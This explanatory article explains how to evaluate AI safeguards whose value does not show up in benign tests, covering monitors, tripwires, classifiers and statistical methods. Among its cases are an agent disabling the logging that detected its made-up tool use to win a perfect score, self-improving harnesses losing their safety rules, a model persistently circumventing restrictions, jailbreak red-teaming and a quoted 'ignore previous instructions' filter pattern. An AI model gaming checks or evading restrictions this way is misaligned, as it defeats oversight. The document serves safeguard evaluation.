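# How to measure and justify AI safeguards that show no benefit in ordinary tests

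## What these safeguards are and what they cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Safeguards include filters on what the system reads, checks on what it does, alarms, limits, and rules in its training that discourage harmful behaviour. Many have no visible effect until something goes wrong, but they add computing bills, delays and interruptions to work every day, so whoever pays for them always has a reason to question whether they are worth having.

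Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands with little supervision. A second AI model, the monitor, checks each command before it runs and blocks any that look dangerous. An engineer switches the monitor off and reruns the team's usual benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks. The score does not fall, the agent finishes sooner, and the run costs less. Someone then proposes removing the monitor permanently.

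The figures at that meeting could resemble those in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026). The paper describes a monitor, built to stop attacks, that intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system and has a language model decide the doubtful ones. On 85 tasks taken from real bug reports, none of which included an attack, the agent solved 72.94% with the monitor and 71.47% without it, a difference of about one task. The average task took 108 seconds with the monitor and 60 without, and the monitor added 38%, or $0.0036, to the cost of each. Anyone who saw only these results would switch the monitor off, even though the tests did not measure whether it stops attacks.

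### Demand, benign cost and ablation

In the broad sense, a safeguard is any part of a system or its training meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, covers a narrower class, technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, lists cases from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour in which an agent trying to finish a job deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, or uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

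A demand is an event that a safeguard exists to handle, such as an attack, an attempt to cheat, or a dangerous action that nobody intended. The term comes from industrial safety. An emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant stays idle until a demand occurs, such as the pressure leaving its safe range. According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, a system works in "low demand mode" if it has to act no more than once a year. Engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when a demand occurs. The rating does not include how smoothly the plant runs the rest of the time.

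A benign evaluation uses only normal tasks, with no attack, no opportunity to cheat and no failure for the safeguard to act on. A safeguard's benign cost is the expense, delay, blocked harmless requests and lost tasks it causes under those conditions. Bhowmik (2026) describes the imbalance in *The Price of Safety*: "The benefit is rare, but the cost is always there."

Even a safeguard's drawbacks can be hard to see in a headline score. Bhowmik tested four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text among the things an agent remembers between sessions. All the test conversations were ordinary. None of the defences detectably lowered the accuracy of the agent's answers. Yet one of them, which uses a model to discard memories that look untrustworthy, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a blind audit of 50 discarded memories, only two had content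 that justified discarding them.

The engineer ran an ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes. Ablations are a standard way to find out what each part of a machine-learning system contributes. This was a good ablation, but it ran on a benign evaluation, so it measured the monitor's benign cost.

### Monitors, tripwires and anti-gaming penalties

A monitor is a person, program or second model that inspects behaviour and flags what looks dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its "auto mode". In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The monitor is meant to block that command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

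In ordinary use, a monitor takes computing and time, and it occasionally blocks harmless work. The amounts depend heavily on the design. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that a separate model that screens requests adds about 25% more computing, while a small detector that reuses the main model's calculations adds almost none. In *ClawSentry* (2026), agents' success rate on clean tasks fell from 100% to 98.7% with the monitor in place. When a person is the monitor, the work takes attention, which people try to save. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks bypassed.

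A tripwire is a planted signal or preset limit that legitimate activity should never touch, so touching it raises an alarm or stops the system. A common example is a fake password left in a file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so whoever tries it has probably broken in. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising it under the name "honeytokens", which covers fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later applied it to password databases by adding decoy entries that set off an alarm when a thief uses them.

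A fake password takes almost no effort to maintain. In ordinary use, the harm from a tripwire comes mainly from harmless visitors setting it off, and AI agents may do so where a person would not. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) planted a fake key in a small laboratory system and gave a harmless agent the correct key for its job. The agent found and used the fake key instead, and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model, but it is enough to disprove the assumption that only intruders touch the bait.

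An anti-gaming penalty is a deduction, in training or in scoring, for reaching a high score without doing the intended task. Developers need it because of what Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification, where the objective a developer writes down is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. For example, if a developer wants working code and rewards an agent for passing tests, the agent can get the reward by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. A deduction for changing the test files removes the incentive to do this.

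The penalty also applies when an agent changes a test because the test was wrong, and somebody has to pay for the check that detects changes. If a benchmark can be gamed, scores can drop further because the penalty removes points the agent got without doing the work. In a results table, this drop looks the same as a loss of skill.

### Why a safeguard may be silent

Suppose someone at the meeting opens the monitor's log and finds that it has caught nothing real in a year. The four possible explanations call for different decisions.

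A safeguard may show no benefit because the test placed no demand on it. One of Bhowmik's defences was a filter that searches for eight patterns of suspicious wording, such as "ignore previous instructions". It never fired in 750 turns of conversation, each processed three times. The conversations contained no attacks, so a working filter should not have fired. A shutdown system in low demand mode can likewise go a year or more without having to act, and plant operators don't treat this as a reason to remove it.

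The log may also be empty because the safeguard deterred the demand. An employee who knows that a monitor checks every command may never try to steal data through the agent, and a model may stop editing tests once its training no longer rewards this. In that case the safeguard is working, and the demands may come back after somebody removes it. But the log would look the same if nobody would have tried anyway.

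The safeguard may also be broken. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* describes how this happens to hardware, whose components fail at random. Some failures shut the plant down unnecessarily, and people notice those. Others prevent the system from acting when it has to, and they stay hidden if the system's self-checks miss them. The chance that such a hidden failure has already occurred grows until somebody finds and repairs it.

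This happens in software too. Another of Bhowmik's defences blocks any text that did not come from the user, but the test conversations did not record where text came from, and the system treated every line as the user's. The check therefore could not have blocked anything. When Bhowmik first combined all four defences, the one that filters memories lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. That fault caused a crash, which revealed it before the reported runs. Bhowmik points out that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

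The last explanation is that the safeguard works as its builders intended but is useless. Ghifiardi's first experiment had tripwires of this kind, including a fake internal interface and a backup file containing a fake key. In two runs the attacking agent touched neither. It read a real key that a debugging page leaked, and exported the protected records in six requests. Every tripwire was working, but no alarm went off because none of them was on the route the attacker took.

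Whether a safeguard is useless depends on what it is for. In Ghifiardi's next experiment, the trap was a fake key placed exactly where the leak had been. An ablation compared 20 attack sessions with the leak closed and no trap against 20 with the trap in its place. The attacker exported nothing in either set, though with only 20 sessions the true rate could still be as high as 16%. The trap therefore added no measurable prevention, but it did identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of the 20 sessions, which closing the leak could not do. An owner would have reason to keep the trap if they wanted to know about break-ins as well as prevent the theft of records.

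### A coding agent in numbers

The following invented figures illustrate the decision about the monitor. The company's coding agent does 1,000,000 tasks a year. Running the monitor costs $20,000 a year, and reviewing its 1,000 false alarms costs another $50,000, at $50 of staff time each. The benign cost is therefore $70,000 a year, or seven cents a task, mostly for review. A successful incident, such as the loss of a production database, would cost $5 million. The monitor stops 80% of attempts.

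That last figure is invented, like the others, but it is plausible. Anthropic found that the auto mode monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In a later Anthropic study with paid testers, the monitor blocked 89% of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands it judged.

The yearly value of the monitor is the chance of a demand in that year, times the share of demands the monitor stops, times the loss from a successful one, minus the benign cost:

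V = p × s × L − C

In the example, s is 0.8, L is $5 million and C is $70,000. Without the monitor, the company expects to lose p × L in a year. With it, the share 1 − s still gets through, so the expected loss is p × (1 − s) × L. The monitor's benefit is the difference, p × s × L, from which the company subtracts C.

Safety engineers have long worked with the first two factors. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that in the low-demand case, the accident rate depends on the demand rate and the probability of failure on demand. A monitor that stops 80% of attempts has a 20% probability of failure on demand.

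The formula assumes that a second demand in the same year is too unlikely to matter. Where demands are frequent, p must instead be the expected number of demands in the year. p must also describe the year the company would have had without the monitor, so it has to include the attempts the monitor deters as well as those it stops. Otherwise a monitor that deterred every attacker would reduce p to zero and appear worthless.

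The company can read C off its invoices and timesheets, and it can estimate L from what it would have to rebuild, repay or defend in court. To learn s, it has to expose the monitor to real or staged demands, because it would see a year without alarms if s were zero, and also if s were 0.8 but no demand occurred. The hardest value to estimate is p, and the company may never have a good estimate of it. It can still calculate the break-even probability, which is the value of p at which V is zero, and ask whether the real probability is likely to be higher.

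## Why normal tests and quiet records say little about a safeguard's value

The engineer who wants to remove the monitor has a benchmark without attacks and a log without real alarms. These are weak evidence for removing it, because both would look much the same if the monitor were about to save the company $5 million.

### A search on normal tasks ends at zero

Suppose the company can choose how strict a safeguard is. Call the setting w. It could be the size of an anti-gaming penalty or the share of commands that the monitor checks, and at w = 0 the safeguard is off. If the agent scores B with the safeguard off and loses c points for each unit of strictness, its score on a benign evaluation is

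S(w) = B − c × w

If c is above zero, the score is highest at w = 0. More careful tuning cannot change this, because no term in the formula raises the score as w grows. The straight line is a simplification, but w = 0 is also the best setting for any safeguard that lowers the score on benign inputs more as it gets stricter.

To get a different answer, someone has to put demands into the test and count the harm. If a share q of the cases are demands, and the safeguard prevents harm worth g(w) points in each, the score is roughly

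S(w) = B − c × w + q × g(w)

In a benign evaluation q is zero, so the last term vanishes however large g is.

Sometimes c is zero or negative. In Joos and Pradel's benchmark, the agent solved about one more task with the monitor than without it. A search that counted only solved tasks would have kept the monitor by luck, but one that also counted time or money might have dropped it.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports experiments with safeguards that place either a small or a large burden on self-improving agents. These agents edit their own harness, the instructions and rules around a fixed model. After each edit, an automatic gate runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps one of them. The harness started with four written safety rules. In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting one rule at a time to see whether the gate would accept the deletion. About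 one task in ten contained a trap, such as another user's working password, but the simplest gates counted only completed tasks.

In one setting, deleting a rule changed task success too little for a 40-task batch to detect. A gate that accepted any higher score still let through 48% of the deletions. Five of the six harnesses under this gate lost their protection, and four of those ended with no rules. The apparent gains were noise, since the final versions solved 36% of new harmless tasks, compared with 40% for the original. When the gate required a statistically significant improvement, it accepted 4% of deletions, and all six harnesses stayed protected.

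The stricter gate stopped working when a rule lowered task success enough for the test to detect. In an experiment by So and colleagues, a rule that told the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything was made to lower task success by 15 percentage points. All six harnesses kept their protection with 20 tasks per batch but lost it with 40, because the larger batch could detect that the agent did better without the rule. More data normally improves a test, but here it brought the search closer to the highest score, which was the score without the safeguard.

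The researchers planted most of these deletions, so we can't infer from the results how often real products lose safeguards this way. In 18 other runs, they told a model to make the harness cheaper and let it rewrite the harness freely. The model rarely deleted a whole rule, but it rewrote the checks inside the rules. On their own, the rewritten rules let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

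Human developers can make the same mistake with an ordinary ablation. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) removed components one at a time from an agent that does software security tasks. Removing any one of three tools lowered benchmark success by 9 to 20 percentage points, while removing a "loop guard" had no measurable effect. A team that kept only the components that raised the score would delete the guard, even though the benchmark doesn't show whether it matters elsewhere.

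### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A self-modifying agent can also raise its score by disabling the tool that measures its faults. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and saves working versions to build on. In the main experiment, its success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

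In a separate run, the researchers tried to stop the agent from making up tool use. When its underlying model had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote, for example, that it had run the tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2, with higher scores for less made-up tool use.

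One version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the logging of the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker found nothing even though the model was still inventing things. The best version that did not cheat scored 1.67, so a search that took the highest score would have chosen the version with the disabled detector.

The fault did occur during the test, so this was not a benign evaluation. But the score counted only the inventions that the detector caught, so a working detector could only lower it, as a larger w does in the formula. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. The markers, however, were in code that the agent could edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping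 safeguards where an agent can't modify them and having people review the modified code before use.

Moving the safeguard out of reach does not help if the safeguard is the model's own tendency to refuse. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store notes on how they had completed harmless tasks and reuse them later. All seven models became less safe on all three sets of dangerous tasks, although nobody had changed the models or deleted a rule. On one set of browser tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% against GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length, the rates for the browser tasks stayed close to where they had started, so the content of the notes was responsible. The notes contained instructions for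 completing tasks but no guidance on when to stop, because the agents had never needed to stop during the harmless tasks.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of similar declines when agents modified their models, memories, tools or workflows. It calls it an open question whether such an agent can stay safe through repeated changes without human input.

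### What ten quiet years rule out

The monitor's log comes from real use, but a log with no demands only sets an upper limit on how likely a demand is. If each year independently has the same probability p of a demand, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give the observed record a probability below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

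This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. By this rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a true death rate of up to 3%. The approximation works for n above 30, so for ten years without an event it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

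| Yearly chance of a demand | Probability of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 1.75% | 84% | 170 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 26% | 5% | 10 |

The 1.75% row matters to the company because it is the monitor's break-even probability, $70,000 ÷ (0.8 × $5 million). The company should expect a ten-year record to be quiet at that rate, and also at half or twice that rate. It would need 170 quiet years to rule the rate out, and by then the agents and attackers would no longer resemble those in the early records.

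Someone who wants to keep the monitor can misuse the same arithmetic. Putting the 26% limit into the value formula values the monitor at about $970,000 a year, but 26% is only the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the real rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend starting from whatever else is known about the risk, which for the company might include how often similar firms have had such incidents.

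The calculation above assumes that the company would have noticed any demand, but a monitor's log contains only the demands it caught. Ten years without a true alarm therefore put an upper bound only on p × s, the chance that a demand occurs and the monitor catches it.

Ten years without a loss are even less informative while the monitor is running. Suppose one attempt occurs every year. A monitor that stops 80% of attempts has an 11% chance of stopping all ten. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the company cannot rule out even yearly attacks. The lack of losses does not prove that nobody attacks, because the monitor may have stopped the attempts.

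The number of trials matters just as much when a developer reports a clean test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0%, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, does not show that no events occurred. For example, one event in 300 trials is also 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

### One real alarm among a thousand

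A log can look worthless to reviewers even when it contains a real alarm. In a year with one real attempt, the company's monitor raises 1,000 false alarms and an expected 0.8 true ones, so about one alarm in 1,250 is real. There is a one-in-five chance that the monitor misses the attempt, in which case every alarm that year is false. If attempts come at the break-even rate, reviewers can expect one true alarm every 71 years, among about 71,000 false ones.

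Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why this happens even to good detectors. Let r be the share of all cases that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

When attacks are very rare, r is tiny and 1 − r is almost 1, so the false-alarm rate decides the result. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. He cited studies of plant operators which suggest that most people no longer trust an alarm that is wrong half the time.

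The reverse calculation, the share of unflagged tasks that are harmless, makes even a bad monitor look excellent. Of the company's million tasks, about 999,000 raise no alarm. Suppose there is one attack in the year. If the monitor catches 80% of attacks, 99.99998% of the unflagged tasks are harmless. If it catches none, the figure is still 99.9999%, so anyone who judges the monitor by this percentage will approve of it whether or not it works.

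Benchmarks often hide the problem by including far more attacks than occur in practice. If 8% of the company's tasks were attacks, 98.6% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, compared with 0.08% if one task in a million were an attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns that F1, a common score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in deployment. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) rescored a group of monitors as if 8% of cases were malicious, based on the rate of malicious user requests. Most companies would expect a far lower rate of attacks, but even at 8%, none of the monitors met both of the paper's requirements, which were at most 25% missed cases and at least 70% correct alarms.

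A monitor can still be worth buying when few of its alarms are real. In a year with one attempt, the company spends $50,000 on reviews for an expected 0.8 true alarms, or $62,500 per true alarm. That is cheap if each true alarm prevents a $5 million loss. But the calculation holds only if the reviewer reads the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, even though a year of false alarms gives them little reason to.

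### OpenAI's five months

OpenAI has a much larger record than the imaginary company. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, had examined tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. It checks the agent's reasoning and actions, rates how serious any misbehaviour is, and sends suspicious cases to people. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately pursues a hidden aim.

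The monitor was not completely broken. It raised alerts when staff staged misbehaviour, and it flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own. It was also useful for moderately severe cases. OpenAI says that it found some that people would probably have missed, and that one of them led the company to rewrite an instruction that had encouraged an agent to work around an access restriction.

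The monitor could still miss the most serious cases. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that matching the employees' reports means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The alerts from staged tests are better evidence, because the testers knew what the monitor should find. But nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many tests raised no alert. OpenAI also reports a perfect result on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but says the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

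What zero alerts imply about the true rate of serious cases depends heavily on the monitor's detection rate, which is missing. By the rule of three, zero alerts in ten million trajectories, a low reading of "tens of millions", limit the rate of *detected* cases to about three in ten million. The true rate could then be up to about four in ten million if the monitor recognises 80% of serious cases, or 300 in ten million if it recognises 1%. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real use. The limit also assumes independent trials, but these trajectories probably came from a small number of closely related models.

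Quite possibly, no serious demand occurred. OpenAI had found no evidence of scheming or of motives beyond the assigned task, and I see nothing in the record that suggests otherwise.

The monitor may also have deterred misbehaviour, since these agents can inspect documentation and code behind OpenAI's safeguards. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare monitored with unmonitored activity, for example in a randomised trial.

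A quiet record also doesn't rule out that the monitor is in the wrong place. This one reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end, which is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. Up to 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, was outside its coverage, so as many as 10,000 of every ten million trajectories could have gone unmonitored.

### When a quiet record does count

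Ten years without an incident is only weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose a manager thinks the yearly chance of a demand is equally likely to be 1.75% or zero. If no demand occurs in ten years, and any demand would have been noticed, the manager should lower the probability of the 1.75% rate from 50% to 46%. A change that small is hardly a reason to cancel a safeguard.

A quiet record is much stronger evidence when demands on the safeguard should have been frequent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer. This result multiplies the odds that the model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14, but multiplies the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. A tester would expect about five harmful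 answers at a rate of 1% but none or one at 0.1%, so seeing none is surprising only at the higher rate.

The same reasoning can work in a safeguard's favour. Suppose the company learns from a separate source, such as its network provider's records, that attackers made 24 independent attempts on its agent last year. If none caused a loss, and only the monitor could have stopped them, the rule of three applies to the attempts. At 95% confidence, the exact formula gives a miss rate of at most 12%, so the monitor stops at least 88% of such attempts. Because the company knows how many attacks occurred, it can learn more about s from this one year than from ten years with no recorded attacks.

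If the monitor raised no alarm during those 24 attempts, the quiet log would be strong evidence against the monitor, since one that catches 80% of attempts has practically no chance of missing all 24. The company needs the separate source in both cases because the monitor's own log doesn't record the attempts it missed.

The attempts also have to be independent. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A hundred attempts by one attacker using one method are similarly weak evidence about the next attacker. For tests, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability, to measure how often the procedure detects that capability. Without that rate, nobody can tell how strongly a clean result suggests that the capability is absent.

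Even a well-founded record applies only to the system that produced it. In one run by So and colleagues, a gate that checked every trap in its batch for harm accepted three deletions in a row, because the remaining safety rules still prevented the harm. The final harness misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model, but in 57.5% with a weaker model that relied on different rules.

A more capable model can also make an old record obsolete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published four months after the monitoring figures, describes a new internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When this model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had usually given up. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had not captured.

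OpenAI then added a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. Several weeks of use followed without any serious circumvention. Those weeks would be weak evidence on their own, but the replay had already tested the safeguards on situations known to have led to misbehavior.

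## Comparing a system with and without the safeguard

OpenAI's replay tested its new safeguards on misbehaviour that had already happened. The engineer with the coding agent can instead collect a set of normal tasks and a set of attacks, then run both sets with the monitor off and again with it on. This paired test gives four results, while the engineer's ablation gave only two.

### The four cells

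Suppose the company uses 500 normal tasks and 100 staged attacks, with these invented results:

| | Normal use: tasks completed | Under attack: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor off | 360 of 500 (72%) | 60 of 100 |
| Monitor on | 355 of 500 (71%) | 12 of 100 |

The monitor's downside is the difference between the rows in normal use. With the monitor on, the agent completes five fewer tasks, a drop of one percentage point, and the company must also count the added expense and delay. The benefit is the difference between the rows under attack, where the monitor prevents 48 of the 60 attacks that succeed without it.

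The engineer's ablation covered only the normal-use column. A red team (testers who attack a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator) often fills in only the bottom right cell. It would report that 88 of 100 attacks failed, and a reader might credit the monitor with all 88, although 40 would have failed without it.

The value formula assumed that every attempt succeeds when the monitor is off, but here only 60 in 100 do, so s depends on which attempts p counts. It is 0.48 if p counts every attempt, and 48 ÷ 60, or 0.8, if p counts only attempts that would succeed without the monitor. Using 0.8 when p counts every attempt overstates the monitor's benefit by two-thirds.

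Both rows have to use the same cases. If the monitor faces this month's attacks and the unprotected agent faced last month's, nobody can tell whether the monitor helped or the attacks got weaker. Using the same cases also makes a small cost easier to detect. Suppose 15 of the 500 tasks succeed only without the monitor and 10 succeed only with it. The other 475 turn out the same either way. If b and c are the numbers of tasks that change in each direction, and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is

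√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This comes to 1.0 percentage point. If each row used a different 500 tasks, it would be 2.9 points, and the company would need about eight times as many tasks to match the paired test's precision. Even the paired test can't distinguish a one-point drop in performance from no drop, but its result makes a drop of much more than three points unlikely.

An agent may also complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a defence that does nothing unless the user attaches an image, so their text-only runs compared each undefended model with itself. In ten such comparisons of 100 prompts each, the number of successful attacks differed by up to seven, and up to 28 prompts received a different verdict. Testers who run each case several times both with and without the safeguard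 are less likely to mistake this noise for an effect of the safeguard.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published both columns of figures for a safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two additional models that guard the main one. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off. The researchers trained both on artificial examples they generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content.

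Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. Without them, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The 86% comes from prompts about chemical weapons, after the researchers had discarded any that failed against a model with no safety training, so it doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks work in ordinary use. Another test used prompts sampled from human red-teamers, many of whom had reworded the forbidden questions to get past the classifiers. Of those prompts, 14% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 0.5% succeeded with them. The classifiers reduced the success rate by 81.6 percentage points in the first test and 13.5 in the second, but in both they stopped about 95% of the attacks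 that would otherwise have succeeded. The sixfold difference in percentage points comes mostly from the choice of attacks. The tests used different versions of the classifiers, so the similar proportions could be a coincidence.

The researchers tested normal use on 5,000 real conversations and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also estimated that the classifiers would add 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, but the error margins behind that judgement treat the two refusal rates as separate samples. If the comparison used the same answers with and without the classifiers, the classifiers could only add refusals, so the 19 extra refusals would be a real, though small, drawback.

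This burden falls mainly on people who ask about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry-related user queries by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry exam questions. A company that sells to laboratories would learn little from the average over all conversations.

### What the red teams found

Sharma and colleagues also had people attack an early prototype. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten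 questions.

That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The red-team result comes from the prototype and the 0.38-point increase in refusals from a later version, so putting both in one table would wrongly suggest that a single system produced them. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by the classifiers, using eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody got the system to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would not have.

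One report on the prototype at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of words) after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this, so the "on" row should come from testing the whole system as users will use it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing. A small detector that reuses the main model's own calculations screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. The detector can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing. In a month of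 live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Anthropic compares this refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. But the 0.38% came from a small sample and an earlier set of classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. The reduction in computation is much larger and better established.

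The red team for the new system worked for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, with rewards of up to $35,000. It found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. The older two-classifier design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence that the new system is better. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

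The comparison between the red teams isn't paired either. Between the campaigns, the researchers replaced half the questions and changed how they paid participants, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The new system may well be harder to break, but these results don't establish that. More skilled or better-paid attackers could also change the result for either system.

### How cost is mismeasured

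A paired test can also misjudge how much a safeguard reduces performance if the system tested is unusual. This has happened with defences against backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data. For example, an image classifier might mislabel any picture with a certain small pattern in the corner. A backdoor defence tries to remove this behaviour from the finished model, usually by retraining the model or deleting parts of it. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, applies each defence to a poisoned model and reports how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary pictures.

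Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this figure combines the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor with the accuracy the defence would take from any model. To separate the two, they train a twin model with the same recipe but almost no poisoned data, and run the same defence on it. The benchmark's software doesn't allow training without any poisoned images, so the twin gets at most ten, and the researchers keep it only if the attack works less than 5% of the time. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

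On one standard attack, seven of the eight defences reduced the clean twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined it. For two defences, the twin lost more accuracy than the entire published loss. Someone who plans to run such a defence on every model they download, most of which are probably clean, needs to know how much accuracy the twin loses.

In some of the benchmark's results, a defence also seemed to make the model better. Xu and colleagues traced these results to a training setting used for three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which improve its final accuracy. For these attacks, the first reduction in the size of the adjustments was due just as training stopped, so it never happened. This left the models undertrained, so defences that include more training improved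 them.

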